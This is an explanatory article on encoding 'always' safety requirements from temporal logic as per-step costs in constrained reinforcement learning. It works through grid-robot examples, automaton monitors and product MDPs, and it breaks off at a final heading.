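# "Always safe" as a per-step penalty: temporal-logic invariants in reinforcement learning

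## What do "always", "episode" and "cost" mean here?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot or a program, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. Temporal logic is a formal language for statements about how things change over time, and computer scientists took it up in the 1970s to prove programs correct. Some researchers in safe reinforcement learning combine the two by writing a safety requirement as a formula, then turning the formula into a cost that the agent incurs when it breaks the requirement. The simplest such requirement has the form "always φ", where φ (the Greek letter phi) is a condition that can be checked at a single moment. "Never collide" has this form because it means that the robot is clear of the obstacle at every moment.

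### A robot, an obstacle and a grid

*Synthesizing Safe Policies under Probabilistic Constraints with Reinforcement Learning and Bayesian Model Checking* (Belzner and Wirsing, 2021) gives a small example. A robot on a five-by-five grid, with columns and rows numbered from 0 to 4, has to reach a target in the corner cell (0,0). At each step the robot moves one cell in any of the four directions or stays in place. At the same time, an obstacle on the grid makes one of those five moves at random. The robot or obstacle stays in place if its move would take it off the grid.

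Belzner and Wirsing allow one or four collisions, depending on the setting, and require the robot to stay within that limit with a probability of at least 0.9. Requiring that the robot never share the obstacle's cell is stricter and simpler, and it suits the purpose better.

The standard model for such a problem is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each step, and the probabilities of the next state, which depend only on the current state and the chosen action. On the grid, a state is a pair of cells, one for the robot and one for the obstacle, so there are 25 × 25 = 625 states. The reward is −1 for every step, so the robot gets a higher total by finishing in fewer steps.

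A policy gives the agent an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. An episode is one finite run under a policy. It has n transitions and n+1 states, s_0 to s_n, counting the starting state. On the grid, an episode ends when the robot reaches the target or after 50 transitions, whichever comes first. The return is the sum of the rewards in an episode, and the learner looks for the policy with the highest expected return. Belzner and Wirsing use the plain sum, while many authors give later rewards less weight by multiplying in a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, once more at each step.

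A state property is a true-or-false condition on a single state. Designers build them from basic facts with "and", "or" and "not". Here, φ means "the robot and the obstacle are in different cells", and *home* means "the robot is on the target".

The table writes out three possible episodes from the same start. Each entry gives the robot's cell first and the obstacle's second.

| State | Run A | Run B | Run C |
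|---|---|---|---|
| s_0 | (2,1), (0,2) | (2,1), (0,2) | (2,1), (0,2) |
| s_1 | (1,1), (0,1) | (1,1), (0,1) | (1,1), (0,1) |
| s_2 | (1,0), (0,1) | (1,1), (1,1): collision | (1,0), (0,1) |
| s_3 | (0,0), (0,2): home | (1,0), (1,2) | (0,0), (0,0): home, collision |
| s_4 | | (0,0), (1,2): home | |

In run B the robot waits for one step and the obstacle moves into it. In run C the robot makes the same moves as in run A, but the obstacle moves onto the target at the same moment. Runs A and C both have a return of −3, so the reward alone does not distinguish a clean arrival from a crash.

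### Next, eventually, until, always

Pnueli (1977), in *The Temporal Logic of Programs*, brought temporal logic into the study of programs, using two operators, "eventually" and "always". He was thinking mainly of operating systems and other programs that run side by side, though he noted that the same framework covers programs that drive robots. He counted the present as part of the future, which matters for the grid because "always φ" then includes the state in which the run begins.

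The versions in common use today also have "next" and "until". *On the temporal analysis of fairness* (1980) added "until" because some responsiveness and fairness requirements needed it. All four operators turn state properties, which are true or false of a single state, into formulas that are true or false of a whole run.

"Next φ" (○φ) holds on a run when s_1 satisfies φ. It holds on all three runs in the table, including the two with collisions, because it depends only on the state after the first move. "Next home" fails on all three.

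"Eventually home" (◇home) holds when at least one state from s_0 to s_n satisfies *home*. All three runs satisfy the formula, since A and C reach home at s_3 and B does at s_4. What happens before then doesn't affect the result.

"φ until home" (φ U home) is more demanding. Some state s_j must satisfy *home*, and every state before s_j must satisfy φ. Run A passes. Run B fails because of the collision at s_2, two steps before the robot gets home. Run C passes even though the robot collides in the state where it arrives home, because "until" requires φ only in the states before that one.

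"Always φ" (□φ) holds when every state from s_0 to s_n satisfies φ. Only run A meets this condition. One can also define "always" using "eventually", since φ always holds exactly when "not φ" does not eventually hold.

The last state of a finite run has no successor, so "next" can be read in two ways. Patrizi, in slides for a 2021–2022 course at Sapienza University, distinguishes the ordinary "next φ", which requires that a next step exists and that φ holds there, from "weak next φ", which requires φ only if there is a next step. Under the ordinary reading, "always next φ" fails on every finite run, whatever the robot does, because the final state has no next step. "Always φ" on its own doesn't have this problem, because it checks each state without requiring a next one.

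### Invariants, safety and liveness

An invariant is a requirement of the form □φ, where φ is a state property. *Safety and Liveness Properties* (Katoen, 2007) defines it as one propositional condition that holds at every position of the run. The idea is older than its temporal-logic notation. *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (Lamport, 1977) used it for a program that passes messages through a buffer with room for b messages, where the number of messages in the buffer must always stay between 0 and b. Pnueli sorted requirements by how many points in time are needed to state them. An invariant needs only one, since each state passes or fails independently of the others.

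Lamport's paper also introduced the distinction between safety properties, which state that something will not happen, and liveness properties, which state that something must happen. Every invariant is a safety property, but not every safety property is an invariant. Suppose the robot must not step on to the target before it has visited a charging point in the opposite corner. This is a safety property but not an invariant, because whether the robot may be on the target depends on whether it has already visited the charging point. Checking this rule step by step therefore requires some memory, such as a small automaton that follows the run.

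*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) made the division exact. It treats a run as an infinite sequence of states. If a program stops, its final state repeats forever. A requirement is a safety property if every run that violates it has a finite beginning after which no continuation can satisfy the requirement. Later writers call such a beginning a bad prefix. A requirement is a liveness property if every finite beginning has at least one continuation that satisfies the requirement.

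Only a safety violation is therefore certain to show in finite time. In run B, the collision at s_2 violates □φ, and nothing the robot does afterwards can undo it. A robot that has circled the grid for a thousand steps has not yet violated "eventually home", because it might still go home later. It violates that requirement only if it stays away forever, which no finite run can show. Adding a deadline makes the requirement a safety property, because a robot that is not home by step 50 has visibly violated "home within 50 steps".

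An observer can confirm "eventually home" as soon as the robot arrives, but on an endless run no observer can ever confirm "always φ", only that φ has held so far. Finite observation can neither confirm nor refute some liveness properties, such as "the robot returns to the charging point again and again, without end".

Many useful requirements combine safety and liveness. Alpern and Schneider give "until" as an example. "φ until home" requires that no collision happens before the robot is home, which is a safety property, and that the robot eventually gets home, which is a liveness property. They prove that every requirement can be split into a safety property and a liveness property.

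In practice, the difference affects when a learning agent can be penalized. If a violation shows at a definite step, the designer can attach a cost to that step. Violations of a pure liveness requirement don't show at any particular step, so there is no step to attach the cost to.

### Why designers keep cost apart from reward

The usual framework for such charges is the constrained MDP, an MDP with one or more cost functions next to its reward. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, describe it as the prevalent formalism in safe reinforcement learning. The agent maximises its expected return, subject to the condition that the expected total of each cost stays at or below a limit d:

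maximise E[total reward] subject to E[total cost] ≤ d.

On the grid, the reward is still −1 per step. The cost of a step is zero if the state the robot reaches satisfies φ, and positive if it does not.

Subtracting a penalty for collisions from the reward is simpler than keeping a separate cost, but it fixes how many saved steps make up for one collision. Suppose the penalty is 10, and a short cut saves the robot one step at a 5% risk of a single collision. The short cut gains 1 and loses 0.5 on average, so a robot that maximises return will take it. With a penalty of 100, the expected loss is 5 and the robot will go round. In both cases the designer has decided, probably without meaning to, how much risk a saved step is worth, and that decision changes if someone later doubles the reward for speed.

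A separate cost lets the designer state the limit directly. Many algorithms still combine reward and cost into one objective, with a multiplier on the cost, but the designer no longer has to guess the multiplier. Kushwaha and colleagues explain that the algorithm raises it while the cost is above the limit and lowers it when the cost is below. They interpret its final value as the "price" of violating the constraint. The separation also makes results easier to judge, because a researcher can report the robot's speed and collision rate separately.

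Belzner and Wirsing make the same distinction in terms of requirements. They treat reaching the target quickly as an optimisation goal, which the agent should pursue as far as it can, and avoiding the obstacle as a constraint, which limits what behaviour is acceptable.

If d is above zero, the best policy may well use up the whole allowance, which is hard to reconcile with the word "never". Suppose a fast route averages 0.1 collisions per episode, a slow route averages none, and the limit is 0.05. The optimal policy then chooses between the routes at random, taking the fast one half the time. Kushwaha and colleagues therefore treat a constraint that must hold at every step as stricter than a limit on expected cost, and harder for a learning agent to meet.

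The robot can meet the strict requirement on this grid if it starts in a different cell from the obstacle. It always has at least three cells to choose from, counting the one it is in. As long as the two are in different cells, the obstacle's next move can reach at most two of those, so the robot can always choose a safe one.

### Why begin with a formula

Starting from □φ, instead of writing the cost function directly, settles what counts as a violation before anyone picks a number. Each run either satisfies the formula or violates it. Two teams may disagree about whether a collision should have a cost of 10 or 1,000, but if they share the formula, they will agree that run A is acceptable and that runs B and C are not. Run C is a useful test case because it violates □φ but satisfies "φ until home".

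The formula also exposes some awkward cases. Belzner and Wirsing draw both starting cells at random, so the robot and the obstacle begin in the same cell in one episode out of 25 on average. Such an episode violates □φ even though the robot has not yet moved, so no policy can be expected to satisfy the formula in more than 96% of episodes. A designer who finds this unfair can exclude such starts. Either way, it is important to notice the limit before training, to avoid spending weeks trying to exceed it.

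φ also fails to rule out some collisions between steps. Suppose the robot is at (1,0) and the obstacle at (0,0), and they swap places in one step. They are in different cells before and after the step, so φ holds throughout and the run passes, even though two physical machines would have collided halfway. Because the cost of this move is zero, increasing the penalty won't discourage it. The requirement itself has to change, and the new version needs some memory of the previous step, because a swap is visible only when two successive states are compared.

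Formulas can also contain simple mistakes. In the draft of Belzner and Wirsing's paper, the text describes a robot that must avoid the obstacle, but the printed condition compares the robot's cell with the target's, evidently by mistake. A reader can find this error by checking one line against one sentence. It would probably be harder to find in a reward function that combined speed, collisions and hand-tuned weights in a single number.

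## How does an "always" requirement become a cost on each step?

Once a designer has settled on □φ, the learner still needs a number at every step. Belzner and Wirsing get that number from a short rule. When the agent takes action a in state s and reaches state s', the cost is

C(s, a, s') = 0 if s' satisfies φ, and a positive number if it doesn't.

No transition leads into s_0, so the starting state needs a charge of its own. Belzner and Wirsing call it c(s_0) and set it to 0 if s_0 satisfies φ and to 1 if it doesn't. The cumulative cost of an episode is then

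total = c(s_0) + C(s_0, a_0, s_1) + C(s_1, a_1, s_2) + … + C(s_{n−1}, a_{n−1}, s_n).

This sum has n+1 terms, one for each state, and Belzner and Wirsing state that it is zero exactly when the episode satisfies □φ.

Their main text allows any positive cost for a violation, and they suggest making it larger for more severe ones. In their appendix, every violation costs 1, so the total is the number of states that violate φ. They prefer this count to pass or fail because it gives the learner a finer signal. A policy that has gone from six collisions per episode to two still fails every time, but the count shows the progress.

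### Adding up one episode

Run D uses the same five-by-five grid and the same start as runs A, B and C. The robot waits for one step, as in run B, but the obstacle stays with it for two states. Each violation carries a penalty of 1.

| State | Robot | Obstacle | φ holds? | Charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s_0 | (2,1) | (0,2) | yes | 0 |
| s_1 | (1,1) | (0,1) | yes | 0 |
| s_2 | (1,1) | (1,1) | no | 1 |
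| s_3 | (1,0) | (1,0) | no | 1 |
| s_4 | (0,0) | (1,1) | yes | 0 |

The total cost for run D is 0 + 0 + 1 + 1 + 0 = 2. In run B the obstacle moves away after the collision at s_2, so the total is 1. Run C also totals 1, from the collision in its last state, and run A totals 0. Runs B and D have the same return, −4, so only their costs reflect that D had two collisions and B had one.

### Why a total of zero means "always φ"

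Belzner and Wirsing give no proof of the equivalence, but it takes only a few lines.

Assume first that the episode satisfies □φ. Then s_0 satisfies φ, so c(s_0) is 0. Every transition reaches a state that satisfies φ, so every transition costs 0, and the n+1 terms sum to 0.

Now suppose the episode violates □φ, and let s_k be a state that fails φ. If k is 0, then c(s_0) is 1. If k is larger, the transition from s_{k−1} into s_k has a positive cost. Either way the sum contains a positive term, and no term is negative, so the total is positive. An episode with a total of zero therefore contains no violation.

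If each violating state adds a penalty of at least m, the total is at least m times the number of violating states. With penalties of 0 and 1, an episode's total is either 0 or at least 1, which helps a program distinguish a true zero from a rounding error. Penalties that depend on severity may leave no such gap. A robot that barely overlaps an obstacle might incur a penalty of 0.000001, even though it violates □φ just as a head-on crash does.

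Ganai, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, prove a version of the equivalence for discounted costs averaged over episodes, and their proof also relies on costs being non-negative. They take a non-negative cost function as given, rather than deriving one from φ, and define the safe states as those where it is zero. Every violation therefore has a positive cost by definition, but the designer still has to check whether the zero-cost states are the ones people would call safe.

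The construction extends easily to several rules. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating LTL Constraints into PPO for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write each rule, such as "always no collision", in linear temporal logic (LTL), which includes the □ operator, and train with PPO, a widely used learning algorithm. A monitor for each rule issues a non-negative cost when the agent breaks that rule. They weight these costs by importance and add them up. A rule with zero weight would be ignored, but if all the weights are positive and all the rules are invariants, the total is zero exactly when the episode satisfies every rule.

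Zhang and colleagues also include goals, such as reaching a destination, and an unmet goal adds a cost at each step until the agent reaches it. On the grid, a goal cost of 1 for each state reached before home would give run A a total of 2, for s_1 and s_2, even though the robot did nothing wrong. With goals included, a positive total no longer shows that something unsafe happened, so the researcher has to check the collision costs separately.

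### Credits can hide a collision

The second half of the proof requires that no cost be negative. A designer who wanted to encourage good behaviour might assign a cost of −0.25 to each safe state and keep the cost of 1 for a collision. Run A, with four safe states and no collision, then totals −1. Run B, with four safe states and one collision, totals 1 − 4 × 0.25 = 0, so a total of zero no longer means that a run was safe.

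Curi, Lederer and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Confidence-Based Filters*, point out this trap for discounted totals. With the same credit of 0.25 and charge of 1, and with γ = 0.8, a run that starts in an unsafe state and then stays safe forever totals 1 − 0.25 × (0.8 + 0.64 + …) = 1 − 0.25 × 4 = 0. They lower the threshold by the most that later credits could contribute. In this example, no run with an unsafe start can total less than 0, so a total below 0 proves that the starting state is safe. (A run that is always safe totals −1.25.) With charges of 0 and 1, there are no credits to allow for, so any total below 1 proves that the starting state is safe.

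Credits can also arise when the designer measures danger on a scale and subtracts a limit. Xiong, Du and Huang (2023), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints*, give each state a danger level between 0 and 1 and call it unsafe if the level exceeds a threshold τ. With τ = 0.5, three states at levels 0.9, 0.3 and 0.3 differ from the threshold by +0.4, −0.2 and −0.2, which add up to zero even though the first state is unsafe. Xiong and colleagues count only the positive part, max(level − τ, 0), so the total is 0.4 and the two safe states no longer offset the unsafe one.

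Negative costs are sometimes deliberate. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) want to keep the probability of a violation below a chosen δ, and they build that allowance into the cost. If an episode has five charged states and δ is 0.1, a safe state costs −0.02 and an unsafe one 0.98. Without discounting, an episode's total is the number of violations minus δ, so it is −0.1 with no violations, 0.9 with one and 1.9 with two. The total still identifies the safe episodes, but the test is now "at most zero" instead of "exactly zero". The 0.02 reductions are too small to offset a violation within an episode because they add up to only 0.1. They matter when costs are averaged over many episodes, which is what Mestres and colleagues designed them for.

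In *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) restrict costs to the range from 0 to 1 and say in a footnote that excluding negative values is important for their proofs.

Each violation must also have a cost above zero, and this condition can fail at the edge of the safe region. In Belzner and Wirsing's other test problem, an agent follows a randomly moving particle around a square. φ requires a distance of at least 0.1 between them, with a small number of permitted exceptions. A natural cost is the shortfall, max(0.1 − distance, 0), which fits this φ exactly. But if φ required a distance of "more than 0.1", a distance of exactly 0.1 would violate it and have zero cost. This will almost never matter in simulations with real-valued positions, but it could happen often on a grid, where distances take only a few values.

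### Every state needs a charge

Belzner and Wirsing's total includes c(s_0), the cost of the starting state. Without it, the total would be zero for an episode in which the robot and the obstacle start in the same cell, then separate and never meet again, because every transition costs 0. This term is easy to omit in code. In Zhang and colleagues' system, for example, the learner receives each cost together with the state it has just reached, so the cost of the starting state would have to come from somewhere else.

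Assigning the cost to the state that the agent leaves has the opposite problem. *FISAR* (2020), a paper on safe reinforcement learning with neural networks, turns limits on individual state-action pairs into a limit on a sum. It gives each acceptable pair a cost of 0 and any other pair a cost of 1, and requires the undiscounted sum over a finite episode to be at most 0. Because no cost is negative, the sum meets this limit only if every pair is acceptable, so the conversion is correct for pairs. But if the agent takes no action in the last state, s_n, that state belongs to no pair and gets no cost. In run C the robot leaves three safe states and collides in the fourth, so the total is 0 despite the crash.

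As in Belzner and Wirsing, the remedy is to add one penalty for the final state. A designer could instead penalize each transition for both its start and end states. Intermediate states would then count twice, and run D's total penalty would be 4 instead of 2, but the total would still be zero for safe episodes only.

Whatever the convention, the formula and the sum have to cover the same states. Belzner and Wirsing's main text mistakenly lists the path of an episode as s_0 to s_{n−1}, while the formula requires φ to hold from s_0 to s_n and the sum includes a cost for s_n. Run C has n = 3, so its path by that definition is s_0, s_1, s_2, which contains no collision. A check of every state on that path would show that the run satisfies □φ, yet its total cost is 1. A programmer who took the path from the main text and the sum from the equation would write a checker that passes every episode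 whose only collision is in the last state, and a trainer that penalizes those same episodes. The appendices give the path as s_0 to s_n, which restores the equivalence.

The requirement and the costs can also cover the same states and still leave one out. Mestres and colleagues number the states of an episode from s_0 to s_{T+1}, but both their safety requirement and their costs stop at s_T. Their result relating the two is correct but doesn't cover s_{T+1}, the state that the last action leads to, so a robot could collide on arrival, as in run C, without violating the requirement. Wachi and colleagues define both the count of unsafe states and the event "some state is unsafe" from the first state onwards. The inequality they quote to connect the two starts both one state later. It holds in either version, but it can fail if the count comes from one and the event from the other.

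The last state is easier to miss when an episode ends early. A program that stops at the target before computing the cost of arriving there will record run C as having no violations.

### What the cost function needs as input

Belzner and Wirsing's cost function has three inputs, s, a and s', but many authors write c(s, a), using only the state and the action. The difference can matter when an action's outcome is random. At s_1 in run B, the robot is at (1,1) and the obstacle is next to it at (0,1). If the robot waits, the obstacle moves into it with probability 0.2. A function of s and a alone can't reflect what the obstacle then did, so it can at best assign the average cost, 0.2, every time the robot waits there. Over many episodes the average total is the same, but the individual totals are wrong, because the robot gets a cost of 0.2 for waiting whether or not the obstacle hits it. The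 equivalence is about single episodes, so the cost has to depend on s'.

The inputs must also include everything that φ refers to. In Belzner and Wirsing's experiments, φ permits a fixed number of collisions, so the state contains a collision counter as well as the two positions. If the limit is one, the collision at s_2 in run D costs 0 and the one at s_3 costs 1. A cost function that received only the positions couldn't distinguish a first collision at (1,0) from a second one there. Belzner and Wirsing do not pass the counter to the policy. This doesn't affect the equivalence, which concerns only how a completed episode is assessed, but it may well affect how sensibly the policy can act.

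The same problem arises in a simpler form on a real robot when φ covers obstacles on all sides but the cost is computed from a forward-facing camera. A collision from behind then adds no cost.

Even a cost function that takes the full state as input does not measure what happens between two states. The swap of cells on the grid is one example, and the particle problem has a continuous counterpart. The agent and the particle can each move by up to 0.1 per step along each axis, so if the agent is at (0,0) and the particle is at (0.1,0.1), they can change places in one step. The cost is zero because they are about 0.14 apart before and after the move, which is more than the required 0.1. Yet if both travel in straight lines at constant speed, they meet halfway.

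Here, requiring a larger distance rules out the collision without any memory of the previous step. The two bodies can move at most 0.283 relative to each other in one step. If they are at least D apart at both ends of the step, they are never closer than the square root of D² − 0.02 in between. Requiring 0.174 instead of 0.1 therefore keeps them at least 0.1 apart at all times, but also forbids some safe states. A shorter time step would reduce the extra margin.

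### Sum, maximum or first violation

The designer can combine an episode's n+1 penalties into one number by adding them, taking the largest, or counting only the first violation's penalty. If the penalty is positive in every state that violates φ and zero in every other state, all three results are zero when no state in the episode violates φ and positive when at least one does.

They differ as soon as a step violates the requirement. In the next table, a collision carries a penalty of 1 if the robot was waiting and 3 if it was moving.

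| Run | Charges above zero | Sum | Maximum | First only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 at s_2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 3 at s_3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| D | 1 at s_2, 3 at s_3 | 4 | 3 | 1 |

Run D is the worst by the sum and ties with run C by the maximum. If only the first violation counts, D is no worse than B, and C is the worst of the four. The same run is safe under all three measures, but a learner will be steered differently depending on which one it tries to reduce.

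Ganai and colleagues compare the sum with the maximum, which an earlier method, reachability constrained reinforcement learning, uses to measure safety. They find that the maximum gives a weak signal. If an agent scrapes an obstacle three times, at a cost of 1 each, and then crashes at a cost of 3, the sum is 6 and the maximum is 3. If it learns to avoid the scrapes but still crashes, the sum falls to 3 but the maximum doesn't change. The maximum also doesn't limit the number of smaller violations, since further scrapes after the crash don't raise it. The sum reflects both the severity and number of violations.

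A drawback of the sum is that it depends on how often the designer samples the run. If a robot leans against an obstacle for one second, it violates the requirement in 10 states at 10 samples per second and in 100 states at 100 samples per second. The total is ten times as high for the same behavior. The maximum is the same at both rates, as is a penalty for the first violation only.

Counting only the first violation is closest to the formula, because once φ has failed, □φ is false whatever happens next. *SCPO* (2023), a paper on learning with a separate estimate of safety, gets the same effect by giving each safe state the value 1 and each unsafe state the value 0, then multiplying the values. The first 0 makes the product 0 from then on, so every state after a violation counts as unsafe too. As a result, once the robot has hit the obstacle in run D, it has no reason to avoid hitting it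 again. The rule also needs memory, because the penalty for a collision depends on whether there has been one before. Ending the episode at the first violation removes the need for memory, but on this grid it would also end the penalty of one point per step, so crashing early would improve the robot's return.

Like these choices, discounting changes the size of the total but not which episodes are safe. The discounted total multiplies the charge for state s_k by γ to the power k. If γ is above 0, each of these weights is positive in a finite episode, so the proof still holds. With the charges from the table, run D totals 0.81 × 1 + 0.729 × 3 ≈ 3.0 when γ is 0.9, and 0.25 × 1 + 0.125 × 3 = 0.625 when γ is 0.5. At γ = 0, only the charge for s_0 is left, and all four runs total zero. Wachi and colleagues allow γ = 0 in their definitions, but it must be excluded if a total of zero is to mean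 safe. Very small weights are also risky in practice. When γ is 0.5, a collision in s_50 has a weight below 10^−15, which a program with an ordinary rounding tolerance will treat as zero.

γ can determine which unsafe episode the learner prefers. Suppose a robot is in an unsafe patch with 50 charged states to come. It can stay, at a cost of 1 per state, or drive out through two states that cost 5 each, after which it is safe. Without discounting, staying costs 50 and leaving costs 10. With γ = 0.9, and the first of these states at full weight, staying costs 9.95 and leaving costs 9.5, so leaving is still slightly better. With γ = 0.5, staying costs 2 and leaving costs 7.5, so the robot stays. Ganai and colleagues prove a related general result for deterministic environments with no time limit. If the agent can get back to a state from which it can remain safe, then for any γ close enough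 to 1, the policy with the lowest discounted cost will take it there.

### Charging for near misses

A cost of 0 or 1 doesn't change until the agent crosses the boundary. An agent that passes the particle at a distance of 0.11 has the same cost as one that keeps a distance of 2, so it gets no warning that it is close. Many designers therefore let the cost rise gradually as the agent approaches the boundary. Curi and colleagues allow for such costs because their slope can help common learning algorithms converge.

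For the particle, a designer might set the cost to 1 at distances below 0.1 and 0 at distances of 0.2 or more, and have it fall linearly in between. A total of zero still implies safety, because the distance was at least 0.2 in every state. But a safe episode can now have a nonzero total. An episode with a single state at a distance of 0.15 satisfies □φ and has a total cost of 0.5. With three such states the total is 1.5, which is more than the cost of 1 for a single state in collision.

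The designer has in effect replaced φ with a stricter condition, "at least 0.2 apart", and the equivalence holds for that condition. This may be useful, because a distance of 0.2 in every recorded state is more than the 0.174 needed to rule out collisions between steps. But a researcher who reports the share of episodes with zero cost should say which condition it refers to, because the share of episodes that always satisfy φ could be much higher.

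Mestres and colleagues smooth their cost in a way that still separates safe episodes from unsafe ones. With five charged states and δ = 0.1, an unsafe state costs 0.98 as before, and a safe state costs 0.02 × (e^−h − 1), where h is a safety margin that is never negative on safe states. The cost of a safe state is close to −0.02 far inside the safe region and rises to 0 as h falls to 0. Without discounting, a safe episode totals between −0.1 and 0, and an episode with a violation totals at least 0.9. Mestres and colleagues report that this version, together with a γ below 1, worked better in their experiments than the unsmoothed one.

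It works because all the near misses in an episode add up to less than one violation. The same method fixes the straight-line cost for the particle. An episode of 50 transitions has 51 states, so if the penalty for a near miss never exceeds 0.01, the near misses can add up to 0.51 at most, while a single collision adds 1. An episode is then safe exactly when its total is below 1. The drawback is that the cost rises much more gently as the agent approaches a collision, reaching at most a hundredth of the collision penalty beforehand.

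## What if the requirement depends on more than the current state?

A penalty on individual states works only if a single state can violate the requirement. Some requirements can only be violated by a sequence of states. *Model-Free Learning of Safe yet Effective Controllers* (Bozkurt, Wang and Pajic, 2021) gives the example of a robot on a grid that must never be in cell d twice in a row. In temporal logic this is □¬(d ∧ ○d), where □ means "always" and ○ means "at the next step".

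The grid has five rows and six columns. A move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and slips to each side with probability 0.1. A robot that runs into an obstacle or the edge stays where it is. Cell d lies between an obstacle and the edge, so a robot crossing it fails to leave on its next move with probability 0.2. The robot may pass through d but must not get held up there.

Suppose a designer gives each cell s a fixed penalty c(s), and let x be a cell next to d. The run d, x, d satisfies the requirement, while d, d, x violates it. Both runs contain d twice and x once, so both total 2c(d) + c(x). No choice of penalties, even negative ones, can make one total zero and the other positive. Discounting weights the cells differently in the two runs, but it doesn't help if penalties are non-negative, because the safe run then totals zero only if c(d) and c(x) are both zero, which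 makes the unsafe run total zero too.

A transition cost C(s, a, s') can handle this rule because it takes both s and s' as inputs, so it can equal 1 when both are d. It can also catch the swap on the earlier grid, where the robot and the obstacle change places in one step. But it fails for "never in d three times in a row". The run d, d, x, d, d is safe and d, d, d, x, d is not, yet both go from d to d twice, from d to x once and from x to d once. If the robot takes the same action for the same move, the transition costs add up to the same total in both runs.

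### A monitor with three states

The general solution is to add to the state the information about the past that the requirement depends on. The rule about d is still a safety property, so every run that violates it has a bad prefix, a finite beginning that makes a violation certain however the run continues. For this rule, a prefix is bad if it contains d twice in a row.

A monitor automaton has its own finite set of states. It reads one label for each state of the run, here "d" or "not d", and enters an accepting state when the labels so far form a bad prefix. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) defines its monitors this way, as part of a method that overrides a learning agent's risky actions. The rule about d needs three automaton states.

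| Automaton state | Meaning | Next state after "d" | Next state after "not d" |
|---|---|---|---|
| clear (start) | the robot was not in d at the last state | once | clear |
| once | the robot was in d at the last state | twice | clear |
| twice (accepting) | the robot has been in d twice in a row | twice | twice |

Nothing leads out of "twice", because no later move can undo the violation.

Bozkurt and colleagues' automaton also has three states, but it uses the opposite convention. It accepts safe runs, and once it enters a non-accepting state, it never leaves. Combining this automaton with Goodall and Belardinelli's cost function would penalize every safe step.

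On a finite run, the automaton matches the ordinary reading of "next". A run that enters d in its last state passes, because the robot has no next state in which to be in d again. Under the weak reading, "next d" holds automatically in the last state, so the same run would fail.

### Pairing the monitor with the MDP

The product MDP runs the two side by side. Each of its states is a pair (s, q), where s is a state of the original MDP and q is a state of the automaton. When the robot moves from s to s', the automaton moves from q to the one state q' that its table gives for the label of s'. The pair therefore moves with the original probability:

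P((s, q), a, (s', q')) = P(s, a, s') if q' is the automaton's next state after reading the label of s', and 0 otherwise.

Actions and rewards stay the same. The cost of a transition is 1 if q' is accepting and 0 if it isn't.

In the run below, the robot crosses d without trouble, comes back, and then slips and stays there for a second state.

| State | Cell | Label | Automaton state after reading it | Charge |
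|---|---|---|---|---|
| s_0 | (0,2) | not d | clear | none |
| s_1 | (0,3) | d | once | 0 |
| s_2 | (0,4) | not d | clear | 0 |
| s_3 | (0,3) | d | once | 0 |
| s_4 | (0,3) | d | twice | 1 |
| s_5 | (0,4) | not d | twice | 1 |

The total penalty is 2, although the robot broke the rule only once. Because the automaton never leaves its accepting state, the penalty recurs on every later transition. In an episode with 50 transitions, a violation at s_4 gives a total of 47 and a violation at s_50 gives a total of 1, so the learner can reduce its penalty by delaying a violation as well as by avoiding it. To prevent this, a designer can penalize only the transition that enters the accepting state, which makes every total 0 or 1. Goodall and Belardinelli keep the recurring penalty but discount only after the violation. On an endless run, the total is then 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), whenever the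 violation happens.

The automaton must also read the label of s_0. In Goodall and Belardinelli's definition of the product, the automaton starts before it has read anything and its first transition reads the label of s_1, so it skips s_0. Under that definition, a robot that starts in d and stays there for one step would pass, because the automaton would have read "d" only once. Their theorem correctly starts the automaton after it has read the label of s_0.

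Bozkurt and colleagues' product reads the label of the state the robot leaves, so it registers every violation one step late. This makes no difference on the infinite runs they study. In a finite episode, the product would miss a violation in the last state, so the run in the table would total 0 if it stopped at s_4.

### Every regular safety property becomes an invariant

The same construction works for every regular safety property, meaning that a finite automaton can recognise the property's bad prefixes. Goodall and Belardinelli label a product state "unsafe" if its automaton state is accepting, and adapt a textbook proof that a run violates the requirement exactly when it reaches an unsafe state.

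The automaton is deterministic, so each run of the original MDP corresponds to exactly one run of the product, with the same probability. If the original run violates the requirement, it has a bad prefix, and the automaton is in an accepting state once it has read that prefix. Conversely, if the automaton reaches an accepting state, the labels so far form a bad prefix, so the run violates the requirement. For any policy and starting state, therefore,

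P(the run satisfies the requirement) = 1 − P(the product run reaches an unsafe state).

The requirement on the original MDP becomes "always not unsafe" on the product. This is an invariant, so the equivalence between "always" and a total cost of zero still applies.

Every safety property that a designer can write in linear temporal logic is regular, and so are some that the logic can't express, such as "the lamp is on at every even-numbered step". The property "the robot has never put down more parcels than it has picked up" isn't regular if the number of parcels is unlimited, because a finite automaton can't count without limit. In an episode of 50 steps with at most one parcel per step, though, a counter that goes up to 50 is enough.

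The product also gives the policy the memory it may need. For the rule about d, the automaton's state adds no information beyond the robot's position, because until a violation occurs, the automaton is in "once" exactly when the robot is in d.

The earlier rule, that the robot must visit the charging point before it steps on to the target, depends on where the robot has been. Its monitor needs three states, "not charged", "charged" and "violated", so with 625 pairs of positions the product has up to 1,875 states. No policy based on positions alone can both get the robot home and obey this rule from every start. To get home, the robot must step on to the target from some pair of positions. If an episode starts from that pair, with the robot not yet charged, the same move breaks the rule.

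Even with a correct monitor, the learner can choose a less safe route if the designer combines safety and the task in one formula. Bozkurt and colleagues' robot also has to reach the right-hand side of the grid, which it can do by two routes. The route through d always gets there but breaks the safety rule with probability 0.2. The other route never breaks the rule, but it passes between trap cells, and the robot gets stuck in one with probability 0.36. The route through d therefore satisfies the combined formula with probability 0.8 and the other with only 0.64, so the learner chooses the less safe route. To avoid this, Bozkurt and colleagues maximise the probability of safety first and consider the task only among the safest actions.

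### A packet that someone reads on the way

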